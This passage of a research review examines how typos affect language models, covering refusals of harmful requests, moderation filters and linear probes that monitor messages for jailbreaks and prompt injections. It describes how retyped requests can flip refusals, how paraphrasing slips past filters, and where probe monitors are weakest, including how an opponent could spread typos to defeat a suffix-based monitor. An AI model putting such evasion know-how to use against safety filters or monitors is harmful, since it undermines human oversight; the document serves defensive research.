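Another of their experiments suggests why altering the training instructions made so little difference. They fine-tuned Llama 8B on instructions with all the words shuffled, and it did about as well on clean tests as a model trained on normal instructions. On BBH it scored 62.3 against the other model's 60.9, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. The model can apparently infer much of what it needs from the accompanying text and the answer. If so, training on damaged instructions does little to teach it to decipher them.

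### Typos in the input and errors in the answer

Augmentation relies on keeping the correct answer when the input changes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also tests training on wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. In some runs they put typos in about 10% of the input words. In others they left the input unchanged but reversed the sentiment label or substituted an unrelated answer or translation. They did this at ratios of 20%, 30% and 40%, presumably the share of training examples affected.

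All the test data was clean, so the results show only what each kind of noise costs on ordinary text. At the 40% ratio, the scores were:

| Task and model | Clean training | Typos in the input | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 49.7 |
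| Question answering, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 50.4 |

(GPT-2 translated too badly for its scores to mean much. Its question-answering score with typos jumps from 34.9 at 30% to 44.0 at 40%, which may be a misprint.)

Reversed labels are so harmful because they weaken the link between text and label that the model is trained on. If 40% of positive reviews are labelled "negative", correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 60 to 40, and a model that memorises individual examples will memorise many wrong labels. A review with typos still has the correct label.

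The paper's own table doesn't support its further claim that typos mostly improved performance. Across the three tasks, three models and three noise ratios, the typo-trained model beat the clean-trained one in 12 of 27 comparisons, about what chance would produce if typos made no difference. Single runs also vary a good deal. Llama 2 scored higher with 30% of sentiment labels reversed (95.1) than with none (94.1), which can hardly be a real benefit.

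Light typos in training data probably lower performance on clean text only slightly, which agrees with the clean scores of Alajrami and colleagues. Tao and colleagues found losses of 3 and 4 points, which could come from much heavier noise, but they don't state how strongly noise rate alone affects clean accuracy.

### Correcting the instruction instead

In many applications, a developer writes one instruction and combines it with thousands of inputs, so a bad typo in the instruction can affect every answer. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for the typos that do the most damage in such instructions. They tested two models, Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Flan-T5 Large, on three classification tasks with six instructions each. The search could change letters, but not in function words or the names of the possible labels.

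The chosen typos lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 7.7% of its clean value. Agrawal and colleagues compared several remedies, but not ordinary augmentation. Clean accuracy barely changed under any of them, so the percentage by which a remedy reduced the accuracy drop is close to the share of lost accuracy it recovered.

| Remedy | Accuracy lost to typos | Reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|
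| None | 7.7% | – |
| The model corrects the instruction once | 1.6% | 79% |
| The model corrects it up to five times | 1.5% | 81% |
| A fine-tuned model corrects it up to five times | 3.0% | 61% |
| The model answers with several rewritten instructions and takes a vote | 3.7% | 52% |
| Training makes activations for clean and altered instructions more alike | 5.3% | 31% |
| A program replaces words to make the text more predictable | 11.0% | −43% |

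A model given a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, corrected typos best. Fine-tuning it on 2,900 pairs of altered and original text made it worse at this, although it did better when the attack replaced whole words. The remedy closest to augmentation trained the model to produce similar activations for both texts in such pairs, and it reduced the loss by only 31%.

Correction did much better here than in most of the earlier experiments with spell-checkers. An instruction such as "evaluate the sentiment of the given text" is easy to correct because it is short and predictable, and it needs correcting only once, however many inputs follow. Users' messages are less predictable, and each would need its own correction.

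### Noise rate, task and model size

Results differ on how much noisy training helps, partly because the noise rates differ. Tao and colleagues found consistent gains in accuracy only at 30% character noise, where the models had lost 15 to 36 points. At 10%, two of their four models had lost nothing on the task, so there was nothing to recover. Rates from different papers also need converting before they are compared, because papers define them differently. A 10% rate means one typo per ten words, or about 2% of characters, in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but about five times as many errors in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

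The number of tasks in training also matters, probably because a model trained on a single task is trained on typos in the same kind of text it will later receive. Single-task training produced the best results in this section, for the 7B model on sentiment, and the good results of Krone and colleagues on slot labelling. General instruction tuning covers thousands of tasks, and its recovered shares were between 0% and 21%. But the 7B model lost accuracy on news topics after single-task training, so this approach does not always help.

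Model size explains very little of how much a model benefits from training on noisy instructions. Alajrami and colleagues write that their larger models benefited more, which is true of Llama on MMLU. But Qwen's recovered shares were higher for the 7B model (6% and 20%) than for the 72B model (2% and 0%). Size is also a poor predictor of how fragile a model is before any defence. Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost less accuracy to typos, but larger Qwen models didn't consistently lose less. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, Llama 3 lost 19.2% of its accuracy to altered instructions, averaged over typos and replaced words, while Flan-T5, with about a tenth as many parameters, lost 5.9%.

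## Safety-tuned models and moderation filters

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests much as they teach it to follow instructions, by including such requests and refusals in its training examples. Adding misspelled copies of the requests is an obvious way to keep the model refusing when users make typos. Researchers have measured how typos affect refusals and have tested related kinds of safety training, but they don't seem to have tested this method. They have more closely studied adding altered examples to the training data of moderation filters, though mostly with reworded text.

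### How typos change refusals

David and colleagues measured refusals while checking that typos leave the meaning of a prompt intact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing safeguards. Each model received every request clean, with about three typos, and with typos in every second word. Another language model then compared the reply to each corrupted version with the reply to the clean one. It declined to judge one request, which left 294 pairs of replies (49 requests, three models and two levels of corruption).

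The typos changed the model's decision in 27 pairs (9.2%), 15 from refusal to compliance and 12 the other way. Most changes came from heavy corruption, with reported rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. The paper's wording suggests that these rates cover only changes towards compliance, but they amount to about 22 of the 147 heavily corrupted pairs, and only 15 changes in total were towards compliance. The rates probably count changes in both directions, in which case light corruption changed only about five decisions in 147.

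These figures don't show that typos weaken refusals overall. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time. The refusal rate fell by only three pairs in 294, or 1 percentage point, which is too small a gap to calculate a meaningful recovered share. Counting the two directions separately is more useful. The 15 newly answered requests are a safety problem regardless of the other 12, especially since an attacker can keep retyping a request until one version works.

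A change towards compliance doesn't always produce a harmful answer, however. In David and colleagues' example of typos defeating a refusal, the reply still begins by declining and then offers general information.

### Training a model to answer both versions alike

Consistency training uses a model's own reply to a clean prompt as the target for an altered version of that prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two methods at Google DeepMind. The simpler one trains the model's output:

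1. Take a clean prompt x and make an altered version x̃.
2. Before any further training, have the model reply to x. Call the reply y.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the same reply to x̃, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here π_θ(y | x̃) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the reply y when it receives x̃. The method is close to augmentation, except that the target comes from the model rather than a labelled dataset. Developers who change their rules or train a better model can generate new targets instead of reusing old ones.

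The other method trains the model's activations by penalising the squared distance between its activations for the altered prompt and the original model's activations for the clean one. When Irpan and colleagues applied the penalty to every token, training went wrong, so they applied it only to the tokens after the last difference between the two prompts. That would be a serious limitation for typos, because a typo in the last word of a message leaves almost no tokens to compare.

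They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts altered in two ways. Some included a user's stated preference for a wrong answer. Others were jailbreaks, which wrap text around a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, for example by asking the model to play a role. Training the output and training the activations both made the models less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, by similar amounts, without lowering their MMLU scores. Training the output reduced jailbreaks more than training the activations did. In the wrong-answer test, training on replies from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, generally gave worse results than training on the model's own replies.

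These alterations did not include typos. In the closest result for typos, Agrawal and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost to typos by 31% by training activations in a similar way, but they tested ordinary classification tasks, not refusals.

Consistency training can at best make a model as safe on misspelled requests as it already is on clean ones. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests when they are clean and 90 when they contain typos, perfect consistency would raise the 90 to 95, but the model would still answer the other five. It would also remove any refusals that the typos caused. In the pairs from David and colleagues, it would restore 15 refusals and undo 12. Developers could avoid this by discarding harmful replies and using only the rest as training targets. The risk extends beyond typos, since *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026)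 cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen misalignment already present in a model.

### Typos in safety training

No published experiment seems to have added typos to a model's safety training, kept everything else the same and then measured refusals, so the recovered share for refusals is unmeasured.

The closest parallel to typo training is training on varied sentence forms. According to *Mood Matters* (2026), models learn to refuse harmful requests in familiar forms, particularly commands, and the refusals carry over poorly to other forms. This is partly because the safety data lacks variety, and training on more varied sentences substantially reduced the problem. Safety data may also lack misspellings, since *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) reports no deliberately fragmented prompts in three alignment datasets. The results on sentence form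 are a reason to try typo training but a poor guide to how well it would work, because a reworded request still consists mostly of familiar tokens, while a misspelled one may not.

A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same harmful and harmless requests, with typos in some of both kinds for one copy only. It would need many more requests than the 49 in the existing measurement. If typos turned 5% of refusals into compliance and training halved that to 2.5%, an experimenter would need about 900 harmful requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. (That assumes the usual 5% significance level and independent results for the two models.)

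### Toxicity classifiers and substituted words

Rewording alone can get text past commercial moderation filters. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) paraphrased Reddit comments, and three of four services then passed most of the comments they had previously flagged. Achara and Chhabra didn't test a defence.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, ran a controlled comparison of defences. They trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups. Their attack uses the classifier's gradients to choose replacement words and doesn't misspell anything, so the results are evidence about augmentation in general, not about typos.

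For augmentation, they trained on one attacked example for every three clean ones. They compared this with two other methods. One adds adversarial noise to the embeddings, similar to the basic method of Cohen and colleagues. The other needs no retraining and sets the output of two attention heads, which are components that pass information between tokens, to zero whenever the classifier runs. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean text, then on attacked text.

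| Classifier and dataset | No defence | Augmentation | Embedding noise | Two heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3, 0.2 | 82.9, 45.3 | 83.2, 35.0 | 81.4, 29.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2, 0.0 | 86.5, 58.9 | 86.9, 38.7 | 85.5, 29.8 |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9, 0.0 | 88.7, 65.8 | 95.0, 42.7 | 94.7, 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5, 0.0 | 83.6, 59.1 | 94.9, 69.0 | 93.9, 73.1 |

On ToxiGen, augmentation raised accuracy on attacked text by 45 and 59 points without lowering accuracy on clean text. On Jigsaw, it lowered accuracy on clean text by 6 and 11 points. Augmentation matched head suppression for BERT but scored 14 points lower for RoBERTa.

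The undefended classifiers score close to zero because Furniturewala and Zubiaga kept only the attacks that succeeded, which makes these classifiers look more fragile than they were. The attack on RoBERTa worked for only 33% of the Jigsaw comments. They also appear to have tested the defended classifiers on these stored attacks instead of attacking each one afresh, so the scores don't measure worst-case accuracy.

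A more serious problem with the Jigsaw results is that most of the successful attacks made a harmless comment look toxic, whereas someone trying to evade a filter wants a toxic comment to look harmless. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked comments were toxic, but the attack succeeded on 5,026 comments for BERT and 2,415 for RoBERTa. At least 88% of the successful attacks on BERT and 76% of those on RoBERTa were therefore on harmless comments.

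A defence can do well on such a test by calling more text harmless, and head suppression seems to do that. Suppressing two heads in RoBERTa lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on a clean test in which 10% of the comments were toxic, and by 36.9 points when 90% were toxic. These figures imply that the share of toxic comments RoBERTa caught fell by about 41 points. Suppression appeared to do almost no harm in the main comparison because 92% of the clean Jigsaw comments were harmless.

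The most convincing result for augmentation comes from RoBERTa on ToxiGen, where about 45% of the successful attacks started from toxic text. Even there, the training and test examples came from the same attack.

### A million extra examples for a small filter

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple varied the amount of augmentation. They trained a 300-million-parameter filter, adding up to a million machine-written prompts, half safe and half unsafe. A fifth of the million were paraphrases of existing prompts and the rest were new. Their examples change the tense or substitute synonyms, and the researchers don't mention typos. The table gives F1 scores on four public test sets.

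| Added prompts | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 200,000 | 0.650 | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| 500,000 | 0.661 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| 1 million | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.855 |

Adding more data didn't reliably help. The ToxicChat score was highest with 100,000 extra prompts and then declined, while the WildGuard score stayed below its starting point until the last step. Only the HarmBench score improved steadily. Its scores correspond to catching 73% of unsafe prompts before augmentation and 79% afterwards. HarmBench contains no safe prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a filter that flagged every message would get a perfect score.

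Ilin and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.77 when they kept only the synthetic ToxicChat prompts that closely resembled real ones, compared with 0.55 when they used all one million. If the same holds for typos, imitating real typing errors would help more than generating more random ones.

They also trained a generator to write prompts that the filter found difficult. Because the reward depended only on the filter's loss, the generator learned to write safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, and the reverse, so these examples had the wrong labels. The filter's ToxicChat score fell from 0.686 before it had seen any generated prompts to 0.470 after two rounds of this training. A search for the most damaging typos could fail in the same way, by favouring those that change the meaning, such as "not" for "now".

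### A filter trained on typos

At least one released filter has typos in its training data. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, describe an 8-billion-parameter filter from the software company ServiceNow. They trained it on about 328,000 synthetic examples, 60% of them safe. They added character noise, typing errors and "leetspeak" (letters replaced with similar-looking digits or symbols) to some of the text. They also paraphrased and reordered words.

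Kasundra and colleagues write that these changes make the filter less sensitive to superficial variation. That may be true, but they don't report results for a version trained without the changes or for a misspelled test set, nor do they give the corruption rate or the number of altered examples. AprielGuard did well on public safety tests, catching 89% of unsafe text, compared with 68% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. This is evidence that developers use typo training, but the comparison doesn't show whether the training works, because the two filters also differ in their base models, training data and definitions of harm.

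If developers add typos only to unsafe training examples, the filter can learn to treat typos as a sign of harm, a risk shared by Teja and colleagues' detector of AI-written text. Misspelling safe and unsafe examples at the same rate prevents this. Kasundra and colleagues' overview of their method mentions typographical noise only for generated unsafe content, while their fuller description refers to the training data in general, so it is unclear whether their safe examples also received typos.

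### False alarms on harmless messages

Harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones on most services, so a small rise in false alarms can outweigh a large gain in detection. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1% are harmful, and one message in eight contains a typo. Suppose also that typo training raises the share of misspelled harmful messages the filter catches from 85% to 94%, and the share of misspelled harmless messages it flags from 1% to 2%. The filter would then catch about 110 more harmful messages and wrongly flag about 1,240 more harmless ones. These extra false alarms would affect people who mistype often, such as language learners, more than others.

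Overall accuracy can hide how often a filter flags harmless comments. On Jigsaw's clean test, a filter that never flagged anything would score 92.1%, above the augmented RoBERTa's 83.6%. The augmented classifier must have flagged between 9% of harmless comments, if it missed every toxic one, and 18%, if it caught them all. Before augmentation, it flagged at most 6%.

Typos can also cause false alarms in a system trained only on text without typos. When David and colleagues added a few typos to harmless messages, a probe's score for malicious intent, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by at least 0.185 for 5% of the messages.

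For a safety-tuned model, the equivalent drawback is refusing a harmless request because of its spelling. David and colleagues recorded changes between refusal and compliance only for harmful requests. For harmless ones, they report that replies to the clean and misspelled versions were substantively the same in 82% to 96% of cases under light corruption and 50% to 74% under heavy corruption, depending on the model. Some of the replies that differed may have been worse answers rather than refusals.

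To measure false alarms, developers could start with XSTest, a public test that includes harmless prompts containing words that sound dangerous. AprielGuard scored an F1 of 0.94 on the original version. Developers could add typos to the harmless prompts and count how many a filter flags with and without typo training, which would show how the training affects false alarms. The same prompts would also show how often a safety-tuned model refuses a harmless request because of a typo.

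## Probes on hidden states, with augmentation and its alternatives compared

A probe takes little extra compute because it reads activations the language model has already computed. Developers can also choose which tokens the probe reads, which gives them an alternative to augmentation for handling typos. David and colleagues tried both methods on the same monitor, apparently the only published experiment to do so. Augmentation restored about 70% of the detections lost to typing errors, and changing which tokens the probe reads restored more. The results are much less clear on datasets that were not used to train the probe.

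### The probe and the main test

The monitor is a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. For each message, it takes the activation x from the model's last layer at the final token of the user's turn, a list of 4,096 numbers, and computes a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. A high score means the message is probably malicious. Training adjusts only w and b, so Llama doesn't change.

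The data consists of 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. The 32.4% that are malicious include jailbreaks, harmful requests, scams and prompt injections (text that tries to override a developer's instructions). The rest are harmless and include coding questions, customer support, creative writing and emails. David and colleagues split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, so the training and test messages came from the same sources.

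For the main test, they applied up to five edits to each message, mostly near its end:

- a full stop in place of a final question mark
- a wrong letter, from a neighbouring key, in the last word
- a wrong letter in an earlier word
- a capital letter just before a punctuation mark
- a final full stop added or removed

This changed 3.3 characters per message on average. Only the wrong letters are character noise, and we can't tell how much of the damage they caused because the paper doesn't give the undefended probe's loss for each edit.

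With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages before the edits and 85.4% after. Resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because both figures were already measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The damage looks small on less strict measures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection fell only from 99.5% to 96.7%. The AUC, the probability that a random malicious message scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.998 to 0.993. Most scores barely moved, but 5% of malicious messages lost at least 0.49 on the 0-to-1 scale.

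A more flexible classifier didn't help. David and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that read the same token, and it lost 12.5 points.

### Why the position of a typo matters

David and colleagues put wrong letters into 100 ordinary prompts and compared the model's activations with those for the clean text. At the misspelled token, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average in Llama, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, while its length stayed about the same. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so these figures don't cover typos that split a word into more tokens, as "passwrod" does.

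The angle matters because it limits how far a linear probe's score can move. If the activation has length R and rotates by an angle θ, the distance between its old and new positions is

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert \approx 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

and w·x can change by at most the length of w times that distance. A rotation of 45 degrees moves the activation by 0.77R, and one of 5 degrees by only 0.09R.

The change in the activation faded quickly, to less than 15% of its original size about ten tokens after the typo. This is probably because a token's activation depends heavily on the token itself. Later positions start from the correct token, so the typo affects them only through attention, as one of many earlier tokens.

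The probe is therefore most exposed to errors in the last few tokens of a message. The table shows how far single edits rotated the Llama activation that the probe reads.

| Edit | Distance from the probe's token | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Question mark becomes full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Question mark becomes slash | 1 token | 26.4° |
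| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° |

A slash in place of the final question mark changed the activation about three-quarters as much as replacing the whole prompt.

The position of errors can matter more than their number. In a second test, David and colleagues put a wrong letter in every second word and left the punctuation alone, so any loss came from character noise alone. The undefended linear probe lost 6.9 points, compared with 12.0 points from three or four edits near the end.

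### How much augmentation restored

For augmentation, David and colleagues retrained the linear probe on messages corrupted with four kinds of edit: a wrong letter in the last word, a final full stop added or removed, an early capital, and a changed final punctuation mark. Under the random mixing described earlier (a 50% chance for each edit, and at least one per message), one message in 15 would receive all four. Fewer did in practice because some edits need a particular punctuation mark. The paper doesn't mention keeping clean copies, so λ may have been 1.

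The main test was harder than the training because it applied every edit that a message allowed and included a wrong letter in an earlier word, which never occurred in training.

Augmentation raised detection on corrupted messages from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering 8.4 of the 12.0 points lost (70%). Detection on clean messages stayed at 97.5%. The probe improved on corrupted text without losing accuracy on clean text, so Llama's fixed activations evidently contained enough features that the edits barely disturb.

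The unfamiliar typo doesn't explain the remaining loss. The augmented probe also lost accuracy on single edits that it had trained on:

| Edit in the test | Malicious messages caught | Points below the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | – |
| Question mark becomes full stop | 98.0% | −0.4 |
| Question mark becomes slash | 96.6% | 0.9 |
| Wrong letter in the last word | 95.7% | 1.9 |
| Final full stop added or removed | 95.5% | 2.0 |
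| Early capital | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| Full stop becomes slash | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Full combination | 93.8% | 3.7 |

Replacing a full stop with a slash did as much damage as the full combination, although comparisons between rows are rough because the edits apply to different messages. Training included this edit and no reader would misunderstand the message, which rules out missing error types and destroyed information as sources of the residual loss. The probe's limited capacity and an unstable activation at the token it reads remain possible sources.

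### Reading many tokens instead of one

A probe can combine, or pool, the activations of many tokens. David and colleagues took their designs from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study of misuse monitors at Google DeepMind. In simplified form, the probe gives each token j a score s_j and combines the scores in one of three ways:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j\qquad \text{attention}=\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\qquad \text{MultiMax}=\max_j s_j$$

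The number a_j measures how important token j is, and the probe learns to compute it. The real attention and MultiMax probes do this ten times in parallel and add the results.

Suppose a malicious message has 40 tokens and typos near its end lower the scores of three of them by 1. The average score falls by only 0.075. If typos throughout the message lower 20 scores by 1, the average falls by 0.5. The maximum score doesn't change unless the typos lower the highest one. Attention weighting can also keep corrupted tokens from affecting the result if it has learned to give them little weight.

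The results follow this pattern. The table shows how many points of detection each probe lost, compared with its own clean score.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Wrong letter in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over the whole message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax over the whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

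Every probe that pooled the whole message lost at most 0.5 points to errors near the end. When the errors were spread out, averaging the whole message was much worse than reading one token. Attention and MultiMax did best, but their losses varied by 1.4 to 1.8 points between the five test parts, so there is no reason to prefer one to the other. These figures are residual gaps, and David and colleagues don't list the clean scores behind them, so we can't calculate recovered shares.

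### Reading after a fixed suffix

The other alternative keeps the single-token probe and moves it away from the typos. It relies on the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for each token to avoid reprocessing earlier text.

1. The model reads the user's message and stores the results.
2. In a side branch, the monitor adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens, and the model processes only those tokens.
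3. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the suffix.
4. The monitor discards the branch, and the model answers the original message as if the suffix had never been there.

With the suffix, even a typo in the user's last word is about 30 tokens away from the probe. Developers have to retrain the probe for the new position, but they don't need corrupted examples. The suffix works better in a separate system block than inside the user's message. On Llama's last layer, this placement reduced the rotation at the point where the probe reads by about 9 degrees, or roughly half.

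| Remedy | Clean messages caught | Corrupted messages caught | Recovered share | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 85.4% | – | 12.0 |
| Augmentation | 97.5% | 93.8% | 70% | 3.7 |
| Fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 110% | 0.6 |

The 95% that David and colleagues report for the suffix is the reduction in the residual gap. The same calculation gives 69% for augmentation, which is almost the same as its recovered share because augmentation hardly changed the clean score.

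The suffix does better than augmentation on both measures, but by less than the "order of magnitude" that the paper claims. Its residual gap is about six times smaller. It missed about 14 of every 1,000 corrupted malicious messages, while augmentation missed 62, between four and five times as many.

This result also helps explain why augmentation did not eliminate the loss. The probe placed after the suffix lost only 0.6 points, even though it is as simple as the augmented probe and was never trained on typos. Most of the augmented probe's remaining loss therefore came from the unstable activation at the end of the user's message, and very little from the limits of a linear classifier.

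The main test favours the suffix, however, because most of the edits are at the end of the message, where the original probe reads and the new one doesn't. David and colleagues didn't test the suffix on messages with typos in every second word. Those typos would still be at least 30 tokens from where the new probe reads, but their effects add up. In a separate measurement, two typos together changed later activations by 1.6 to 2.0 times as much as one.

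There is independent evidence that reading a probe after added text can improve detection on clean messages. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence. Probes that read activations after the question did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially with little training data. They did as well or better when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language. The experiments used one version of GPT-4o and didn't include typos.

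### What each remedy costs

All three remedies require developers to run the language model over the training messages again and train a new probe. Augmentation requires nothing more once the new probe is trained, but developers must first guess which errors users will make. The suffix avoids that guesswork.

The suffix adds 30 tokens to every request. David and colleagues timed this on one A100 graphics processor. The table shows how long Llama took to process the messages and how much time the suffix added.

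| Message length | One message at a time | 32 messages together |
|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens | 31.5 ms + 0.3 ms | 201 ms + 71 ms |
| 235 tokens | 34.1 ms + 2.9 ms | 621 ms + 85 ms |
| 560 tokens | 59.6 ms + 1.4 ms | 1,468 ms + 88 ms |
| 1,530 tokens | 141.7 ms + 3.8 ms | 4,152 ms + 135 ms |

The delay is trivial for single messages. A busy service that processes short messages in batches would take 35% longer to read them, but the percentage increase in total time would be smaller because the model also has to write its replies. Each request needs another 3.75 megabytes of memory while the branch exists, so a batch of 32 needs another 120 megabytes.

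Pooling adds no tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that even an attention probe can update its score as each token arrives, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Training a pooled probe takes much more storage than training a single-token probe, because it needs the activations of every token. At two bytes per number, one activation for each of the 168,440 messages takes 1.4 gigabytes. If the messages averaged 200 tokens, storing all their activations would take about 276 gigabytes. David and colleagues point out that a developer who already runs a single-token probe would have to rebuild the monitoring system to switch to pooling.

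### Datasets the probe had not seen

Because the main test drew on the same 29 datasets as the training, a probe could do well partly by recognising which dataset a message came from. David and colleagues therefore also trained probes on 28 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The table gives averages over the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless messages, since both are needed to calculate the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

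| Probe | Clean | Errors near the end | Wrong letter in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 38.9% | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| Last token of the suffix | 47.2% | 42.7% | not tested |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 44.3% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Average of the whole message | 40.6% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Attention | 46.3% | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| MultiMax | 44.3% | 43.4% | 38.1% |

The probes' performance fell far more on unfamiliar datasets than on messages with typos. On unfamiliar data, the original probe caught 38.9% of clean malicious messages, compared with 97.4% in the main test. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, each of the five probes without a suffix also flagged at least 97% of the messages in one dataset of harmless conversations involving software tools.

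The suffix raised detection of malicious messages by about 8 points on clean text but didn't shrink the loss from typos, which was 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. The two measures of recovery give opposite results here. Detection on corrupted messages rose by 7.3 points, about twice the original typo gap, so the recovered share is about 209%. By the method that produced the 95% figure, the gap grew by 29%. The loss was also slightly larger as a share of the clean score, at 9.5% with the suffix and 9.0% without it.

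The small average losses are also misleading because, on two of the seven datasets, the original probe caught less than 3% of malicious messages even without typos, so its detection rate could hardly fall. On a jailbreak dataset where it caught 82.4%, the edits near the end lowered that rate by 11.2 points, nearly as much as in the main test.

Attention pooling caught more corrupted messages than the suffix did, 47.7% against 42.7%. Seven very different datasets are too few to establish which is better. Still, given this result, the suffix's clear win over augmentation in the main test doesn't show that it is the best remedy in general.

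David and colleagues conclude that their probes learned a mixture of malicious intent and features of particular datasets. This also raises a doubt about the main test, because if question marks or full stops helped the probe to recognise a dataset, some of the 12-point loss came from removing them. Brom's fake-news classifier relied on punctuation in the same way.

A follow-up shows that even the suffix's benefit on clean text depends on its wording. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested several suffixes on unseen datasets with three newer or similar models. With a suffix that only asked Llama to read the message carefully, the average detection rate over nine datasets fell from 30.9% to 21.8%. With one that asked Llama to label the message as malicious or benign, it rose to 50.5%. Both suffixes improved detection on a Gemma model, by 17 and 24 points, and on a Qwen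 model, by about 5 points each. They also found that suffixes usually improved pooled probes, so developers could combine the two remedies. They didn't repeat the typo tests, so nobody knows whether the best wording for detection also protects against typos.

### Missing comparisons

The experiment shows that augmentation is worse than a suffix for one kind of probe, on familiar datasets, with errors near the end of the message. David and colleagues didn't test augmentation with pooled probes, with typos spread through the message, or on unseen datasets. Augmentation might do relatively well on spread-out typos, because an attention probe could learn from corrupted examples which tokens to ignore.

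All the probe results for typos come from one layer of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, although the rotation and its decay appeared in three models. The three authors work for Zenity, a security company. They have published their code, which would make it easier for outsiders to check the comparison and test the missing cases.

None of the remedies was tested against typos chosen to defeat it. David and colleagues cite a paper by Yu and colleagues in which character edits to harmful keywords lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to 80% on four models. An opponent who knew that a monitor used a suffix could put typos throughout the message, and the monitor's performance in that case is unknown.

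### Training data and design in Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues compared the effects of training data and probe design on a different problem. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the monitors that Google now uses. They didn't test typos separately. Most of their training messages were short, but the tests included very long messages, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each probe missed.

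| Probe | Long messages | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention, also trained on long messages | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Attention within short windows, highest window counts | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |

Like augmentation, training on long messages adds examples of the expected difficulty to the training data. It almost eliminated misses on long messages, but training required 22 times the resources. The probe in the last row, trained only on short messages, did nearly as well by taking the highest score from any ten-token window, so harmless text elsewhere couldn't dilute an attack's score. Both probes wrongly flagged about 1.2% of long harmless messages.

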